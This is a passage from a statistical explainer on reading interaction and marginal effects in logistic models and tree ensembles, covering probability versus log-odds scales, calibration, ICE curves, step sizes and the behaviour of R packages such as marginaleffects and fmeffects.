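The misreading was common. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles published between 1980 and 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. In *Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, Mize counted 53 such articles in the *American Sociological Review* from 2004 to 2016, 50 of which relied on the coefficient alone.

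The word "correctly" implies that the probability is the quantity of interest, and the replies disputed this. In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2010), Greene replied that tests of interaction effects on the probability may not be informative, and suggested examining the effects without testing them. According to a message on a mailing list archived by Stata (2010), Greene's reason was that a hypothesis test concerns the structure of the model, while effects on the probability are "implications of the specified and estimated model."

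Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates two sources of interaction. In a conceptual interaction the features really modify each other's influence, while a mechanical interaction comes only from the curve of the logistic function. In Simonsohn's example, a buyer's decision depends on liking a house and on its value as an investment, with no product term. Greater liking raises the probability of purchase by 15 percentage points at one level of investment value and by 23 at the next. With a product term of 0.25 added, the total interaction is still negative for good investments (−0.08 over one step), because the buyer is already likely to buy. Simonsohn shares Greene's doubts about averaging interactions. In that example, interactions of +0.11 and −0.08 average to +0.015, which is not close to either value.

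Puhani's *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term* gives a case where the interaction coefficient does have the right sign. A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. A logit version assumes that, without treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount in log-odds, which implies unequal changes in probability. The treatment effect is the observed difference between the changes in probability minus the difference expected without treatment, and it always has the same sign as the interaction coefficient.

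The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison in real data. *Stata tip 87* (Buis 2010) fits a logit model to data on 2,211 American women to see how a college degree relates to holding a high-status job. The model gives the odds, which are the number of women with such a job for each woman without one. The last row of the table gives these odds as probabilities.

| | White women | Black women |
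|---|---|---|
| Odds without a degree | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Odds with a degree | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Difference in odds | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Ratio of odds | 2.47 | 3.65 |
| Difference in probability | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The degree has a larger effect for white women when measured as a difference in odds, but a larger effect for black women when measured as an odds ratio. The effects on probability are almost equal. The interaction was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that the ratios differ, but the same estimates from a larger sample would give the same comparisons. Buis concludes that both odds measures are accurate and that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to control for the groups' different starting odds.

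The argument has since spread beyond logit models. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, considers two income groups whose health responds identically to extreme temperatures, with a marginal effect that grows with exposure. The poorer group is more exposed, so its average marginal effect is larger, even though the two groups have the same effect at any given exposure. Serrano-Serrat treats comparing the groups at their actual exposures and at equal exposures as two legitimate questions, and finds that the two comparisons coincide if the effects are linear or the groups have the same exposure.

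Tree ensembles have no coefficient β₁₂, but both positions have a counterpart. In a boosted model, the gaps between centred ICE curves in log-odds contain only interactions that the trees learned. The gaps in probability also contain the interaction created by the logistic transformation.

### When a forest outputs 0 or 1

A boosted model's score is always finite, so its probability never quite reaches 0 or 1, but a forest's probability often does. If every leaf contains a single class, each tree returns 0 or 1, and a forest of 500 trees can return 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 1. The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, and a single such prediction makes an average log-odds effect infinite or undefined.

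Analysts usually replace 0 with a small number before taking logarithms, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Suppose a change in a feature lowers the predicted probability for one instance from 0.002 to 0. The change in log-odds is −0.7 if the analyst replaces 0 with 0.001, and −7.6 if they replace it with 0.000001. If the predictions for the other 99 instances do not change, the average change in log-odds is −0.007 or −0.076. The average change in probability is −0.00002.

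Probabilities close to 0 or 1 also cause problems on the log-odds scale. In a forest of 500 trees, one extra vote raises the log-odds by 0.008 if the count goes from 250 to 251, and by 0.70 if it goes from 1 to 2. A log-odds ICE plot can therefore show a large movement when only one tree's vote has changed. Goldstein and colleagues plotted a forest that predicts diabetes in 332 Pima Indians on this kind of scale, and found that the curves for skin thickness were flat for many people and rose steeply for others. Part of such a spread can come from the scale, so an analyst should compare the plot with the same one in probability.

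Another way to avoid infinite log-odds is to change the model. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary instance of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with ten positive instances and no negative ones returns a probability of 11/12 instead of 1. The log-odds are then finite, but the effects describe the corrected forest rather than the original.

### Tuning can change an effect and leave accuracy alone

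Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, whereas a marginal effect depends on the exact probabilities. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (Olson and Wyner, 2018) shows that a classifier can be accurate even when its probabilities are far off. The paper simulates 1,000 instances with 50 features. The true probability of the positive class is 0.3 if the first feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise, and the other 49 features are noise. The best possible classifier would be wrong 30% of the time.

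One forest considered a single randomly chosen feature at each split, and another considered 30. Both reached the 30% error rate. The second forest's probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7, while the first forest's were closer to 0.5. With only one candidate per split, the forest usually has to split on noise, so its leaves mix instances from both sides of zero.

The true ICE curve for the first feature rises by 0.4 at zero. Because the features are independent and the first forest's predictions are squeezed, its average curve rises by much less. The error can also go the other way. Olson and Wyner note that if the trees are nearly identical and the forest counts votes, the vote share goes to 0 or 1. In this simulation, one-split trees that divide the data near zero would have class shares of about 0.3 on one side and 0.7 on the other, and almost all would vote for the majority class on each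 side. The curve would jump from about 0 to about 1, and the classification error rate would still be 30%.

Tree depth also affects the quality of the predicted probabilities. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, illustrate this for a single tree with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual class, summed over the classes. Lower scores are better. In their small example, the expected score is 0.50 for a tree without splits, 0.38 for a tree with one split and 0.75 for a tree with pure leaves. Large leaves hide real differences between instances, and tiny leaves give poor estimates of the class shares. In experiments with synthetic and real data, they found that a well-tuned forest gave probabilities as good as or better than those from leading methods of correcting them afterwards. Anyone who plans to report marginal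 effects should therefore tune the forest on the Brier score or a similar measure, because accuracy does not reveal whether the probabilities are squeezed.

### Recalibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the instances with a prediction of 0.8 are positive. Analysts often correct a model that fails this test by passing its output through a further function. Platt scaling, a standard choice, fits that function to held-out data as a logistic regression on the log-odds:

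F′ = a + b · F

The intercept a cancels in any difference, so recalibration multiplies every log-odds effect, and every average of them, by b. Their signs and rankings stay the same if b is positive. Probability effects are not all multiplied by the same factor. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, the first example's effect for z = 0 shrinks from 0.38 to 0.33, but its effect for z = 1 grows from 0.22 to 0.23.

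*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports typical values of b in a careful application. Before any correction, the calibration slope, which is the value of b that best fits the test data, was between 1.00 and 1.02 in simulations and between 0.91 and 1.08 over ten splits of real home-equity credit data. On the real data, an effect of 2 in log-odds would become anything from 1.82 to 2.16. After Platt scaling, the real-data slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.14, so the correction did not reduce the uncertainty.

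Other studies found worse calibration for boosting. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) uses the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies. The error was 0.023 for random forests and 0.082 for boosted trees. Adding synthetic examples of the rarer class with SMOTE raised these errors to 0.033 and 0.089, though the models still ranked cases about as well as before. The paper calls poor calibration inherent to boosting, but the credit models, with slopes near 1, show that this claim is too strong.

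Weighting the rarer class more heavily causes a similar problem. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, reports that it pushes a tree ensemble's predictions towards 0 and 1 and leaves few in between. A single scaling factor cannot correct this shape. The audit found that isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, handled it better. ICE curves drawn after isotonic regression should have longer flat stretches, because all scores on the same step get the same probability, which hides any effect within the step.

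Recalibration can also make a model's probabilities worse. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five methods on 21 classifiers using log-loss, which heavily penalises giving the true class a low probability. Platt scaling reduced log-loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, and the methods generally made CatBoost worse. Accuracy barely changed, and the largest expected gain was about 0.008%. Manokhin and Grønhaug also point out that holding back calibration data leaves less for training. A model trained on less data will contain different trees, so its ICE curves may have steps in different places as well as different heights.

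A well-calibrated model can still give wrong marginal effects. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a tree in which two leaves both predict 1/4. The tree is calibrated if 1/4 of the instances in the two leaves together are positive, even if the true rates are, for example, 0.1 in one leaf and 0.4 in the other. Moving an instance from the first leaf to the second would then have a true effect of 0.3 but an estimated effect of zero. Similarly, a model that predicts the overall positive rate for every instance is perfectly calibrated, but all its marginal effects are zero.

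The usual calibration test also covers only real instances, while an ICE curve consists mostly of altered ones. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) proves a bound on the error of explanations that alter inputs, which depends on the model's calibration on those altered inputs. A follow-up, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), recalibrated models for such inputs. On electricity data, removing the three features that ranked highest after recalibration raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original top three. Both papers study methods that remove sets of features, so the size of the problem for ICE curves is unknown, but ICE curves also depend on predictions for altered inputs.

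### Several classes

With more than two classes, each instance has one ICE curve per class. The class probabilities sum to one before and after any change in a feature, so the changes across classes sum to zero, both for each instance and on average.

In *Techniques to improve ecological interpretability of black-box machine learning models* (2021), Welchowski and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,794 observations of American streams to predict whether the community of small bottom-dwelling animals was in poor, fair or good condition. For features such as human disturbance and watershed area, they drew centred ICE curves in three panels, one per class. If a stream's curve falls by 0.2 in the "good" panel at some feature value, its curves in the other two panels must together rise by 0.2. The third panel can be worked out from the other two, but showing all three lets a reader see where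 the lost probability went.

Welchowski and colleagues list 17 pairs of features with significant interactions for the middle class, "fair", and two for "good". This may be because "fair" lies between the other two classes. Improving a poor stream raises the probability of "fair", but the same improvement in a fair stream lowers it by making "good" more likely. The direction of a feature's effect then depends on the stream's other features, even if they all act in a simple way on its overall health. Adding the probabilities of "fair" and "good" gives the probability of at least fair condition, which avoids this reversal.

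Raw scores are harder to interpret with three classes than with two. Suppose a stream has a score of 0 for each class, so every probability is 1/3. A change in one feature leaves the score for "poor" at 0 and raises "fair" to 1 and "good" to 3. The probabilities of "poor", "fair" and "good" change by −0.29, −0.22 and +0.51. The probability of "fair" falls even though its score rises, because the score for "good" rises more. So even for one instance, the curve of a class's score can move in the opposite direction to its probability. Adding the same number to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

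### Which scale suits which question

Probability is the better scale for making decisions and counting cases. In the first example, when x crosses 5, the model predicts 380 more cases among 1,000 people with z = 0 and 220 more among 1,000 people with z = 1. Someone with a limited budget would want to know about this difference, which doesn't appear on the log-odds scale because the two effects are identical there. The second increase is smaller because probability cannot exceed 1, which is a real limit on how much risk can rise for people already at high risk. Probabilities can also be averaged without trouble when a forest returns 0 or 1.

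Log-odds are better for seeing what a boosted model has learned, because the model adds up its trees' outputs on that scale and the curves don't show interactions created only by converting to probability. They are also better for rare outcomes. A rise in the probability of fraud from 0.001 to 0.01 is a tenfold increase, but on a probability axis it looks the same as a rise from 0.500 to 0.509. In log-odds, the two rises are 2.31 and 0.04.

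Simonsohn recommends choosing the scale to suit the research question. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework. If the question is how much the texts raise the chance of an A, the ceiling for strong students matters and probability is the right scale. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are, Simonsohn would use the logit coefficient, since a strong student may become more involved without any visible change in grade. This second recommendation assumes that log-odds measure involvement evenly along the whole range. Logistic regression builds in that assumption, but a boosted model does so only partly, because its trees can fit interactions wherever the assumption fails. A forest that averages probabilities does not make the assumption, so nonparallel log-odds curves from a forest are weak evidence that two features modify each other's influence.

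## Reading a slope from a staircase

Analysts often want to summarize an ICE curve with one number, the change in a person's predicted risk when the feature rises. A tree ensemble's ICE curve is a staircase, so this number depends on how the analyst measures the change. The examples below use probabilities, but the same definitions work in log-odds.

### Slopes and steps

The derivative marginal effect is the slope of an instance's ICE curve at the instance's observed value:

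dMEᵢ = lim (h → 0) [f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / h

This is a rate, in units of prediction per unit of the feature. The forward marginal effect is the change in the prediction after a step of a stated size h:

fMEᵢ(h) = f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)

This is an amount of change, because it is not divided by h. In a linear model without interactions, a step of 1 changes the prediction by the slope, so the two definitions give the same number and it rarely matters which one a researcher means.

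In the two-tree forest used earlier, however, the two can differ widely. An instance with z = 0 has a predicted probability of 0.2 when x is below 3, 0.4 from 3 up to 5, and 0.7 from 5 onwards. For a new instance with x = 4 and z = 0, five reasonable ways of measuring the effect of x give five different answers.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | The curve is flat around 4 | 0 |
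| Forward step of 1 | 0.7 − 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Central difference, 1 on each side | (0.7 − 0.4) / 2 | 0.15 |
| End to end, from 0 to 10 | (0.7 − 0.2) / 10 | 0.05 |
| Straight line fitted at x = 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Least squares | 0.061 |

All five values are calculated correctly. The first three describe the curve near x = 4, over different distances. The last two describe the curve over its whole range, so those two would be the same for any instance with z = 0.

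It is easy to compute one of these quantities while meaning another. In the Posit forum thread *How should ICE slopes be computed for local marginal effects*, a user trying to reproduce a published map of slopes for British neighbourhoods had fitted a straight line through five points of each ICE curve. The user then realised that this gives an average slope over the feature's whole range, which can hide changes of direction, and that reproducing the map probably required the slope at each neighbourhood's own value.

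### What a tiny step returns

The derivative of a tree ensemble's prediction with respect to a feature is zero except at a finite number of thresholds, where it does not exist. This is true however strongly the feature affects the prediction.

Software usually approximates a derivative by changing the feature very slightly and dividing the change in prediction by the change in the feature. R-universe's *Why FMEs?*, an introduction to the R package `fmeffects`, gives 10⁻⁷ as a typical step. *Slopes (aka Partial derivatives, Marginal Effects, or Trends)* gives a larger default for `marginaleffects`, a package for R and Python. That step is 0.0001 times the feature's range, with half of it on each side of the observed value.

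Across the four instances in the forest's data, x ranges from 2 to 8, so the default step is 0.0006. None of the four lies within 0.0003 of a threshold, so the software returns zero for each. An instance at x = 5 with z = 0 would get (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.0006 = 500. As an ordinary slope, this would mean that the probability rises by 500 for each unit of x.

The average slope over a large dataset can then depend on a single instance. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 instances with z = 0 and x drawn at random between 0 and 10, and the only jump is 0.3 at x = 5. The default step is now 0.001, so there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one instance is close enough to the threshold to cross it. If none is, the average slope is 0. If one is, its slope is 300 and the average is 0.3. Over many such datasets, the software's results would average 0.03 per unit, which is the jump of 0.3 divided by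 the range of 10, but no single dataset gives that value.

Thresholds lie midway between neighbouring values, so for a whole-number feature such as age, most are at points such as 44.5, half a year from any patient's age, and the computed slopes are exactly zero. But a tree sets each threshold using only the patients who reached that node. If a node contains patients aged 44 and 46 but none aged 45, the threshold is exactly 45, the same as the age of any 45-year-old who later reaches the node. With ages spanning 60 years, the default step is 0.006 years. If one tree in a forest of 500 changes its output from 0 to 1 at that threshold, the forest's probability changes by 0.002, and the computed slope is 0.33 per year. The largest slopes in such a table often belong to patients whose age equals a threshold.

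### One number for a dataset

The average marginal effect is the mean of the individual effects, each starting from the instance's own observed values. For forward effects it is

AME(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [f(xᵢ + h, zᵢ) − f(xᵢ, zᵢ)]

The average of the derivative effects has the same form, with the slopes in place of the differences. In the two-tree forest, with its four instances written as (x, z), the results are:

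| Instance | Derivative | Step of 1 | Step of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| (6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| (8, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.025 | +0.05 |

Three analysts could report that x has no effect, a negative effect or a positive effect on average, and all of them would have described this forest correctly. The step size decides the sign because a step of 1 takes the first instance only as far as the threshold at 3, where it gains 0.2, whereas a step of 3 also takes it to the threshold at 5, where it gains another 0.3. The third instance loses 0.3 in both cases. (The step of 3 moves the last instance to x = 11, which is outside the range of the data. That is harmless here but often is not.)

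Two other summaries replace the observed instances with artificial ones. The effect at the means uses a single instance that has the average value of every feature:

MEM(h) = f(x̄ + h, z̄) − f(x̄, z̄)

The effect at representative values uses values x* and z* that the analyst picks:

MER(h) = f(x* + h, z*) − f(x*, z*)

Scholbeck and colleagues match each of the three marginal effects to a different question. The average marginal effect measures how extra body weight changes disease risk on average. The marginal effect at the means measures this change for a patient of average age and weight, and the marginal effect at representative values measures it for a patient with a specified profile.

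The effect at the means works poorly for trees. In the example, x̄ = 5 and z̄ = 0.5, although no instance has z = 0.5. Both of the forest's curves are flat from x = 5 onwards, so the effect is 0 for any positive step. For a step of −1, the effect is −0.3 if z = 0.5 falls in the same branch of Tree B as z = 0, and +0.3 if it falls in the same branch as z = 1. The sign therefore depends on which branch the software uses for a value equal to the split threshold.

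Representative values work better when they describe someone who could exist. With x* = 4 and a step of 1, the effect is +0.3 for z* = 0 and −0.3 for z* = 1. These two effects are more informative about the forest than any of the averages above.

### Derivative ICE plots

An analyst can still get a useful slope from a staircase by smoothing it first. To make a derivative ICE plot, Goldstein and colleagues smooth each ICE curve and compute the numerical derivative of the smoothed curve at every grid point. The plot has one line of slopes per instance. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the ICE curves are parallel and all the slope lines coincide. A second panel shows where the slopes differ by plotting their standard deviation at each value of the feature.

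This shows where an interaction lies. In their forest for Boston house prices, every tract's slope for house age was about zero below an age of roughly 60, while above it some slopes were positive and others negative. Unlike the gaps in a centred ICE plot, these slopes do not depend on a reference value.

The slopes depend on the smoother's own setting, though. The original software used the supersmoother. The current version of ICEbox, their R package, by default uses a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the points inside a moving window and takes the polynomial's slope at the centre. According to the *dice* help page, the default polynomial is quadratic and the window covers 30% of the grid.

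Such a filter, applied to the two-tree forest's z = 0 curve on the grid 0, 1, 2, …, 10, gives a slope at x = 4 of 0.15 with a three-point window, 0.13 with five points, 0.10 with seven and 0.08 with nine. The three-point result matches the central difference in the first table. A wider window spreads each jump over a longer stretch, so at x = 7, two units above the last threshold, the seven-point window still gives a slope of 0.03 even though the forest's prediction is constant there.

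The window is therefore a step size under another name. With a three-point window the slopes for z = 0 and z = 1 are identical, at 0.1, for x = 2 and x = 3, and then separate to 0.15 and −0.15 for x = 4 and x = 5. The plot places the interaction correctly around the threshold at 5, but the heights of the lines reflect the window as well as the forest. (Smoothing the forest itself before differentiating is a different technique with a different purpose.)

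### Distances on ICE curves and partial dependence

A forward marginal effect needs no smoothing and has a simple geometric meaning. It is a vertical distance on the instance's ICE curve, starting from the mark at the observed value:

fMEᵢ(h) = ICEᵢ(xᵢ + h) − ICEᵢ(xᵢ)

For the instance (2, 0), a step of 3 raises the curve from 0.2 at x = 2 to 0.7 at x = 5, a difference of 0.5.

The average marginal effect usually isn't a vertical distance on the partial dependence curve, even though partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves. For example, the partial dependence of the two-tree forest is 0.35 below x = 3 and 0.55 from there on. This curve never falls, but the average marginal effect for a step of 1 is negative.

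The change in partial dependence from v to v + h sets every instance to v and then moves it to v + h, whereas the average marginal effect moves each instance by h from its actual value. At x = 5, partial dependence stays flat because a rise for z = 0 cancels a fall for z = 1. Only one of the four real instances is within a step of 1 below that threshold, and it has z = 1, so the average marginal effect includes the fall but not the rise.

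Scholbeck and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the prediction function is linear in the feature. If each ICE curve is a straight line with its own slope bᵢ, a step of h changes instance i's prediction by h · bᵢ wherever it starts, so both calculations give h times the mean of the bᵢ. They still agree when interactions make the slopes differ between instances. A tree ensemble's ICE curves are straight lines only if they are flat.

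Averaging the changes in partial dependence over the observed values of x gives a closer comparison. In the example, a step of 1 changes partial dependence by 0.2 from x = 2 and by nothing from 4, 6 or 8, an average of +0.05, against −0.025 for the average marginal effect. If x had no interactions, the two averages would be equal, because instances starting at the same x would all change by the same amount. The difference of 0.075 therefore arises entirely because x and z interact and instances with different z have different values of x. Computing both averages is a quick check on a real model. A large gap means that the partial dependence plot and the average marginal effect describe different things, but a small gap doesn't rule out interactions, since it can occur when the features are nearly independent.

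### How much of the path a step describes

A forward effect compares two points and ignores everything between them. A prediction that rises steadily by 0.3 and one that jumps by 0.3 at the last moment have the same forward effect. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore accompany each effect with a non-linearity measure, which compares the path of the prediction with a straight line between the two end points (the secant). Let f(t) be the prediction after a fraction t of the step, s(t) the height of the secant, and f̄ the mean of f(t) over the step. Then

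NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ (f(t) − s(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (f(t) − f̄)² dt

The measure works like R² in a regression. It equals 1 if the prediction follows the secant exactly, and 0 if the secant describes the path no better than a horizontal line at the mean. It is negative, with no lower limit, if the secant does worse than that line. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest treating 0 as the firm boundary for non-linearity and give 0.9 as an example value for an approximately linear path.

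The instance (2, 0) has a forward effect of 0.5 for a step of 3 and for a step of 4, so the effects alone do not distinguish the two steps. The measure is −1.4 for the step of 3, because more than half of the increase happens at the very end, when x reaches 5. It is 0.80 for the step of 4, because both jumps lie inside the interval and the path climbs more evenly.

If a step crosses a single jump, the measure reaches its maximum of 0.67 when the jump is exactly halfway, and it is negative when the jump is in the first or last 21% of the step. A shallow tree therefore can't score 0.9 on a one-jump step, whatever its predictions look like on a larger scale. Five equal jumps at regular intervals give 0.96, and ten give 0.99. If the step crosses no threshold, both integrals in the formula are zero and the measure is undefined, even though the path is straight. Packages also approximate the integrals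 from predictions at a limited number of points, and methods such as Simpson's rule assume the function is smooth between those points.

For these reasons, the measure is most informative for ensembles with many thresholds and steps that cross many of them. Its average over a dataset is sensitive to large negative values, since one value of −50 among 100 instances lowers it by half a point. The *fmeffects* package (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) counts negative values as 0 when it plots the distribution, so the average in the plot differs from the one in the printed summary.

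For one feature, an ICE plot gives the same information in more detail. The measure is more useful when several features change together, such as when a doctor asks about an increase of ten units in blood pressure and fifteen in cholesterol, because ICE plots cannot show three or four features changing at once. The measure then describes only the path along which all the features change in proportion.

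### Choosing the step

The step size is best chosen to fit the question. If a hospital wants to know how losing five kilograms would change predicted risk, the step is −5 when weight is recorded in kilograms and −5,000 when it is in grams. If the question doesn't specify a change, the step can be based on the feature's spread. Scholbeck and colleagues list one standard deviation, a percentage of the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and the mean or median absolute deviation as options.

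A default step of 1 can be far too large for some features. Two tutorials fit a random forest to the same 731 days of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with humidity recorded as a fraction between 0 and 1. Löwe and colleagues raised humidity by 0.01, or one percentage point, and predicted rentals fell by 19.9 on average. When they lowered it by ten points, predicted rentals rose by 108, or 10.8 per point. The marginaleffects tutorial, *Machine Learning*, uses the default step of 1, which adds 100 percentage points to every day's humidity and so pushes it above 100% on any day that starts above zero. Its average effect is −841, a drop of 8.4 per point. The two tutorials trained their forests separately, but that can't explain most of the difference in the per-point figures, since the first two come from the same forest.

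The average marginal effect also depends on the direction of the step. In a linear model, reversing the step reverses the sign of the effect. In the two-tree forest, a step of +2 gives an average marginal effect of −0.025 and a step of −2 gives −0.125, so moving x in either direction lowers the average prediction.

With trees, the step should also be large compared with the distance between neighbouring thresholds. In the example, every positive step below 1 gives an average of exactly 0, steps from 1 up to 3 give −0.025, and larger steps give +0.05. An analyst can compute the average for a range of step sizes and plot the results, which requires one extra set of predictions per step. If the sign is the same for every step that might plausibly matter, the choice of step is unimportant. If the sign changes, no single average marginal effect is a fair summary, and the analyst has to say which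 step they used.

It also helps to report the share of instances whose prediction changed at all. In the example, a step of 1 changes the prediction for two of the four instances. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest that the variance of the effects indicates this share, but counting the non-zero effects is more direct.

### Should derivatives go?

Scholbeck and colleagues want analysts to abandon derivative effects for non-linear models, and trees are only part of their case. Their more general objection is that readers almost always interpret a derivative as the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit, although computing it requires no step size. On a curved function, the tangent may be far from the curve after a one-unit step. In their illustration, the resulting error is almost as large as the actual change. A forward effect is the exact change in the prediction for the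 step the analyst chose, on any model.

They add that, for trees, most instances are on flat parts of the function, so most derivatives are zero, while a sufficiently large step will often cross a threshold. *Marginal Effects*, a set of lecture slides from the Interpretable Machine Learning course at LMU Munich, recommends forward effects for any model that is non-linear or not smooth, and derivatives for linear functions or where they are convenient for analysis.

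Forward effects can be misread in a similar way. Halving the step doesn't halve the effect, according to the slides. The instance (4, 0) gains nothing from a step of 0.5 and 0.3 from a step of either 1 or 2. A reader who scales the reported effect up or down makes the same mistake as the reader of a tangent. Long steps are also more likely than tiny ones to move an instance to where the model has no data, a disadvantage that Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge.

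There is a good case for keeping a rate of change, computed over a step of sensible size, because rates can be compared between studies that used different steps, such as 5 and 10 units. Scholbeck and colleagues note that Gelman and Pardoe proposed such a rate in 2007, a forward difference divided by its step, and called it the "predictive effect". In the dataset of 1,000 instances above, a step of 1 takes about 100 of them across the threshold at 5. The average rate is then close to 0.03 in any sample, whereas the tiny step gave 0 or 0.3. The average slope of a staircase over a population is meaningful, but a step that takes hardly any instances across a threshold measures it poorly.

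Comparing the rates for different step sizes is also a simple test of linearity. In the bicycle data, Löwe and colleagues found that one extra degree of temperature raises predicted rentals by 58 on average, and five extra degrees raise them by 307, or 61 per degree. These rates are close, so "about 60 bicycles per degree" is a reasonable summary of the average effect for steps of this size. The rates for humidity differ, so a similar summary would mislead. Even for temperature, the effects vary widely between days. For one extra degree, the middle half of the effects runs from −20 to +108, and for one day at 8 °C, five extra degrees raised the prediction by 2,699 rentals.

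The disagreement is therefore mostly about the infinitesimal step, which Scholbeck and colleagues are right to reject for tree ensembles. Dividing a forward effect by its step size is harmless as long as the analyst reports the step size with the rate.

### What the packages compute

The `marginaleffects` package has separate functions for the two definitions. `slopes()` computes numerical derivatives with the tiny default step described above, and it accepts a tree ensemble like any other model. An analyst who uses it on a forest can get a table of zeros and conclude that the features don't matter. Setting the step to a meaningful width with the `eps` argument turns the result into a central difference.

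`comparisons()` is the better choice for trees. According to marginaleffects' *Comparisons Between Predictions Made With Different Regressor Values*, supplying a single number moves each instance forward by that amount from its observed value, which gives a forward marginal effect. In version 0.32.0, the named options "sd", "iqr" and "minmax" instead give every row the same low value and the same high value (Debian's *get_comparisons_data_numeric.R*). With "iqr", for example, the function sets the feature to its 25th percentile for all instances and then to its 75th. The average is therefore a difference between two points on the partial dependence curve, not an average marginal effect at observed values.

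In the two-tree forest, x has a standard deviation of 2.58, and a forward step of that size gives −0.025. The "sd" option compares x = 3.71 with x = 6.29 for everyone and gives 0, while "minmax" compares 2 with 8 and gives +0.2. The older R package `margins` also has an "sd" option, but according to *dydx function*, it compares one standard deviation below the mean with one above, an interval twice as wide.

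`fmeffects`, which implements the proposals of Scholbeck and colleagues, uses finite steps instead of derivatives. Its `fme()` function takes a model, a dataset and a step for one or more features, and returns an effect for every instance, along with the non-linearity measure if requested. `ame()` summarizes the effects for all features at once, listing the standard deviation and quartiles beside each average. Its default step is 1, or 0.01 for features with a small range.

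The packages also treat categorical features differently. `marginaleffects` sets every instance to one category and then to another, and averages the difference. `fmeffects` starts from each instance's observed category and leaves out those already in the target category. In the bicycle data, it reports +1,791 rentals for moving the 365 days of the first year into the second, and −1,900 for moving the 366 days of the second year into the first. `marginaleffects` gives a single figure, 1,850, which is close to the average size of the two. The right figure for how much better the first year would have done under second-year conditions is +1,791.

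| Function | Calculation | Result for a tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| `slopes()` | Difference over a tiny step, divided by the step | Mostly 0, with a few very large values |
| `comparisons()` with a number | Forward step from each observed value | Forward marginal effects |
| `comparisons()` with "sd", "iqr" or "minmax" | Same two values for every instance | Change in partial dependence |
| `fme()` and `ame()` | Forward step from each observed value | Forward marginal effects |
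| `dice()` in ICEbox | Slope of the smoothed ICE curve | Depends on the smoothing window |

For forests and boosted trees, `marginaleffects` returns estimates without standard errors. *Machine learning*, a chapter of the package's online book, explains that the usual method for standard errors starts from the uncertainty of a model's coefficients, and these models have no coefficients. In the chapter's example, a boosted model of London rental prices, two extra bedrooms add £23 to the predicted price on average, with no interval reported.

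The penguin example in the package's machine learning tutorial illustrates how much the figure can depend on the model. Three classifiers predict a penguin's sex from its bill length, species and island. One extra millimetre of bill length lowers the predicted probability of being female by 0.101 on average in a logistic regression, 0.098 in a boosted model and 0.076 in a random forest. Changing the species from Adelie to Chinstrap raises it by 0.56, 0.44 and 0.16 respectively.

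## What the average hides

An average marginal effect close to zero may mean that a feature changes nobody's prediction, or that it raises some predictions and lowers others by similar amounts. A partial dependence curve can be flat in both cases, so an analyst has to check the individual curves to tell them apart.

### Cancellation

The partial dependence of x in the two-tree forest is flat from x = 4 to x = 7 because equal rises and falls cancel. The partial dependence of z is flat everywhere because the forest's mean prediction over the four observed values of x is 0.5 whether z is 0 or 1. But changing z moves every instance's prediction by 0.3, up if x is below 5 and down otherwise.

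Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation around this problem. The outcome is a number rather than a class, so the logistic function plays no part:

Y = 0.2 · X₁ − 5 · X₂ + 10 · X₂ · 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + ε

The three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 1. The slope for X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 otherwise, each with probability one half, so the average slope is zero. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and fitted a boosted model whose trees could combine up to three features. Its partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat, although a scatter plot of the data shows that X₂ and Y are related. The ICE plot contained two bundles of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

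The average curve for X₃ is flat as well. Moving X₃ across zero changes the outcome by 10 · X₂, which ranges from −10 to +10 and averages zero. The derivative ICE curves differed from one another only when X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which Goldstein and colleagues call the region of interaction. An analyst who ranked the features by their true average curves would put X₁ first, because its curve, with a slope of 0.2, is the only one that isn't flat. But X₁ can change the outcome by at most 0.4, while X₂ can change it by 10.

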